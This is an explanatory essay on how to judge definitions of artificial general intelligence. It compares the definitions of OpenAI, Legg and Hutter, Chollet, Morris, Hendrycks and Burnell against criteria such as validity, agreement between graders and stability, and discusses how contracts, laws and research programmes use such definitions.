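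Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition but finds it weak on similarity and fruitfulness. By their measure, a machine that checked every possibility and picked the best would be extremely intelligent, but people don't usually call exhaustive search intelligent. Wang accepts that choosing between definitions means weighing the criteria against each other, and that researchers will weigh them differently.

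Chen used the same criteria to compare six kinds of definition, including ones based on IQ tests, adaptation and learning efficiency. He concluded that the most satisfactory was his own, which combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Using the same four criteria, Wang and Chen each preferred his own definition. That needn't be bias, since people often write a definition because they are dissatisfied with the others, but it shows that Carnap's criteria are better at finding faults in definitions than at ranking them.

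### Standards for a measure

Legg and Hutter also listed about a dozen desirable properties for a definition or test of intelligence. It should apply to anything from a fly to a learning program, cover very low and very high levels of intelligence, and not favour a particular culture or species. It should be formal and complete, take account of learning, and not depend on the opinions of human judges. It should also be practical, although their own formula is not, and should not need revision when technology changes.

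Someone could meet nearly all of these requirements with a useless measure, such as the number of different words a system can produce in an hour. The property that would exclude it is validity, meaning that the measure captures intelligence and not something else. Psychologists and educators have worked out in more detail what evidence of validity looks like. Reynolds lists five kinds, which come from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A driving test shows what each one involves:

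| Kind of evidence | Driving test | Test of general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover night driving as well as parking? | Do the tasks cover the abilities in the definition? |
| Response processes | Is the learner watching the road or following a memorized route? | Did the model solve the problem or recall the answer from training? |
| Internal structure | Do people who steer well also brake well? | Do the memory tasks correlate with one another? |
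| Relations with other measures | Do people who pass have fewer crashes? | Do high scorers do better at real jobs? |
| Consequences | Do driving schools stop teaching whatever examiners ignore? | Do companies train their models for the test? |

On this approach, validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. Passing a driving test is good evidence that someone can drive a car but poor evidence that they can drive a bus. In a longer example from Reynolds, a model does well on a broad set of tests, so people conclude that it can reason. They then expect a product built on the model to do professional work, and expect staff to catch its mistakes. Each step needs its own evidence, and even a very high test score can't replace checking whether staff notice the mistakes.

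### A scorecard for definitions

Aguilera Briones published a framework in June 2026 for assessing the definitions themselves. It is called DAF-AGI, short for Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI, and it is meant for governments and others who have to decide whether a definition is fit to serve as a public standard. It has five scored criteria:

- **Testability:** competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome.
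- **Generality:** a system has to show breadth, and nobody can pick the tasks after seeing what it does well.
- **Autonomy:** the definition makes clear whether a system must act on its own or may wait for prompts. Either answer scores well, and only silence scores badly.
- **Comparison:** the definition specifies which people, or what other standard, a system has to match.
- **Stability:** the rule keeps its meaning over time, and revisions don't apply to results that are already known.

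Aguilera Briones grouped definitions into five families, according to what each one counts as an achievement, and scored one example of each:

| Family and example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (a composite of common claims) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
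| Levels of capability (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human test profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The framework deliberately has no total score. A separate audit, also unscored, records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may revise the definition. The audit keeps authors with a stake in the verdict from using a technically good definition to avoid scrutiny.

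Under this framework, only the task-performance family supported the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare systems with a well-educated adult, but they require a system to match that adult in all ten domains. Someone making the claim can choose only the tasks on which systems do well.

Aguilera Briones did all the selecting and scoring without independent raters, but published the rules so that others can try them. The mismatch in the claim remained when Aguilera Briones sorted the definitions differently, but that was not an independent check either.

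A second rater might well disagree with some of the marks. Hendrycks and colleagues score "high" on testability because standardized human tests have a long history, but their grading partly depends on personal judgment. They also score "high" on comparison, despite the missing human baseline. Under the framework's rules, a definition should get "partial" if it leaves open something that could change the verdict, so "partial" looks more accurate on both criteria.

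Part of the evidence is also out of date. Aguilera Briones found that Chollet's approach didn't support the claim, because the best entry in the 2025 competition had solved only about a quarter of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The 2026 winner passed 90%, so that reason no longer holds, although ARC Prize doesn't treat any score as proof of AGI.

### Seven questions

The lists overlap a good deal, and most of what they demand comes down to seven questions:

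1. Do the drafters state which tasks and conditions the definition covers?
2. Is there evidence for its parts and their weights?
3. Do independent graders reach the same result?
4. Have people taken the same tests under the same conditions?
5. Does the measure predict performance on new tasks?
6. What finding would make the drafters revise it?
7. Who decides whether a system has met it?

The third question matters even when the graders are experts. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) cites research in which experienced radiologists looked at the same chest X-ray on different days and contradicted their earlier verdict 20% of the time. Given that inconsistency, two people grading a model on ten domains could easily differ by several points.

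Majumdar would drop the fourth question because people vary so much that "human-level" is only a sociological comparison. There is also no agreed set of tasks to test people on or tools to let them use. But testers can choose a sample of people, describe it and publish the full range of their scores. The result would still be a sociological comparison, but an employer deciding between a person and a machine needs that comparison.

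A simple measure can do well on the fifth question. Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe a study in which 14 trained counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students. The counsellors interviewed each student for 45 minutes and also had school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14. A crude measure of general ability would likewise be useful if it predicted how well systems do unfamiliar work. Burnell and colleagues warn, however, that tests of mental abilities are no substitute for trying a system on the job itself before deploying it.

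The last question concerns countries as well as companies. Most governments had no part in writing any of these definitions. Aguilera Briones calls them "definition-takers" and gives Latin America as an example. Nineteen countries in the region produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. A government can sensibly adopt a foreign definition if its own experts can test it, dispute it and refuse a revision. Handing the definition to a domestic ministry or a national AI company wouldn't be enough, because they may also have a stake in whether a system counts as AGI.

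The table applies the seven questions to the main definitions.

| Definition | Clear scope? | Evidence for parts and weights? | Graders agree? | Human baseline? | Predicts new tasks? | Grounds for revision? | Can outsiders decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Partly. It covers paid work but gives no unit for "most". | No. OpenAI offered none. | No. Counting hours or wages can give opposite verdicts. | No. It doesn't specify which humans. | No. There is no score to predict from. | No. OpenAI has named none. | No. Under the contract, only OpenAI could declare AGI. |
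| Legg and Hutter | Partly. It covers all computable environments but leaves the reference machine open. | Partly. It draws on 71 definitions, but the case for its weights is weak. | Partly. The formula has one answer per machine, but nobody can calculate it. | No. Nobody can calculate a person's exact score either. | No. An exact score isn't available to test. | Partly. After proofs about badly chosen machines, Leike made the weights explicit. | Partly. Anyone can use it but must choose a machine. |
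| Chollet, with ARC-AGI-3 | Partly. The games are clear, but the wider range of tasks is open. | Partly. Infant studies support the assumed knowledge, not the choice of games. | Partly. Moves are easy to count, but Astra's score depends on the harness. | Yes. About 500 members of the public played. | Partly. Success on version 2 carried over to version 3 for some teams but not for leading models. | Partly. ARC Prize published a prediction that failed. | Partly. A nonprofit runs the test but also designs it. |
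| Morris and colleagues' levels | Partly. They cover mental tasks but don't list them. | Partly. They draw on nine earlier proposals, which is evidence of opinion. | No. Each grader would have to choose the tasks. | Partly. They name percentiles of skilled adults but measured none. | No. There is no test. | No. They don't say what would show a level to be misplaced. | No. Google DeepMind rated its own chatbot. |
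| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes. They describe ten domains with tasks and pass marks. | Partly. Human data support most domains but not the equal weights. | No. They report no trial with several graders. | Partly. Some pass marks come from human studies, but no sample took every test. | No. They report no test on unfamiliar jobs. | Partly. Their claim that workarounds for poor memory won't scale is testable. | Partly. Anyone can grade a model, but nobody has to check the result. |
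| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Partly. They list the abilities but not a full set of tasks. | Partly. Research shows that people have these abilities, not that machines need them. | No. There is no published profile to check. | Partly. They describe the sample but have no data from it. | No. They make a prediction but haven't tested it. | Yes. A system with a very weak faculty that still did everything most people can would count against the list. | Partly. They ask for an independent audit. |
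| Correlations between tests | Partly. It depends on which tests the analyst includes. | Yes. Several large studies find positive correlations. | Partly. Analysts agree on a general factor but not on how many others there are. | No. Correlations don't show how models compare with people. | Partly. Eleven benchmarks predict a twelfth well, but office work is another matter. | Yes. Correlations near zero would refute it. | Yes. Anyone can repeat the analysis on public scores. |

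These marks are judgments, and another grader would probably change a few. Adding them up would be a mistake, because defining AGI by correlations gets the best marks in the table but can't show whether any particular system is AGI.

No definition gets a "yes" for agreement between graders, although this is probably the easiest gap to fill. Hendrycks and colleagues could give the same model and instructions to five people who don't work together and publish all five scores. Evidence that a measure predicts performance at unfamiliar jobs would take longer to collect, because somebody has to test the systems on those jobs.

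### Where the standards conflict

A definition can't do well on every standard at once. Everyday words are hard to define, so, as A General Theory of Intelligence's *Working Definition* points out, an exact and simple definition is often less similar to ordinary use. For example, most people would expect a generally intelligent machine to have some creativity, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of faculties because judging whether a new poem or idea is good is so subjective. They test related abilities instead, such as switching between ways of thinking. This makes their list easier to measure, but a system could do well on all of it and still strike people as lacking something important.

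Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that similarity also conflicts with fruitfulness. If a new concept matched the old one perfectly, people couldn't learn anything new from it. Zoologists learned more from their concept of fish because it differed from the fishmonger's. So a definition of AGI isn't necessarily bad if it sometimes has surprising results, but whoever proposes it needs to show what people learn from them.

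Some practical standards conflict too. Keeping test questions private prevents developers from training on them, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the questions because they can't inspect them. An independent auditor with access to the questions, as Burnell and colleagues propose, is a reasonable compromise. A human baseline makes scores meaningful to people, but it also makes humans the standard, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

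Stability conflicts with willingness to revise. When ARC Prize replaced its first test with a harder one, it explained the change publicly and didn't apply it to earlier results. Scores on the two versions still aren't comparable, and Aguilera Briones marks Chollet's definition down for this. Medicine has a partial solution. When American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure, a patient's old reading of 135/85 still meant the same pressure, and only its label changed. AI testers can do the same by publishing the scores for each task and keeping the threshold for AGI separate. Old results then remain usable when a threshold or weight changes, but not when the tasks change.

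### A contract, a law and a research programme

How much standards matter depends on what a definition is for. Brun (2016) distinguishes redesigning a concept to improve a theory from making it more exact for purely practical reasons. A contract mostly needs the second. Two companies need a condition that both can check and neither can easily manipulate, and it doesn't matter much whether the condition resembles what anyone else means by AGI. They may do better to leave the term out of the contract. OpenAI and Microsoft ended up tying their revenue payments to a fixed date, which doesn't measure machine intelligence but is very hard to dispute.

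A law that protects the public has to work before the harm happens, so it can accept more false alarms. Suppose regulators test 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. With a low threshold, they flag all ten and 30 harmless models, while with a higher threshold they flag six dangerous models and two harmless ones. If a flag only means extra safety checks, the low threshold is probably better, because 30 unnecessary checks do less harm than missing four dangerous models. If a flag ended a company's rights under a contract, 30 false alarms would be unacceptable.

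A law also binds people who never agreed to it, so it matters more who decides and whether anyone can appeal. Companies already set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under its framework, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a record of changes, and says it wants independent outside review, but it still certifies its own models. These thresholds don't depend on the term AGI, and a law doesn't have to either if it is meant to prevent a specific harm, such as help with making a biological weapon.

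Researchers can work with a much rougher definition than a court could use, as long as it leads to experiments. They can also use several definitions at once, whereas a contract that contained two without saying which one counted could easily lead to a lawsuit.
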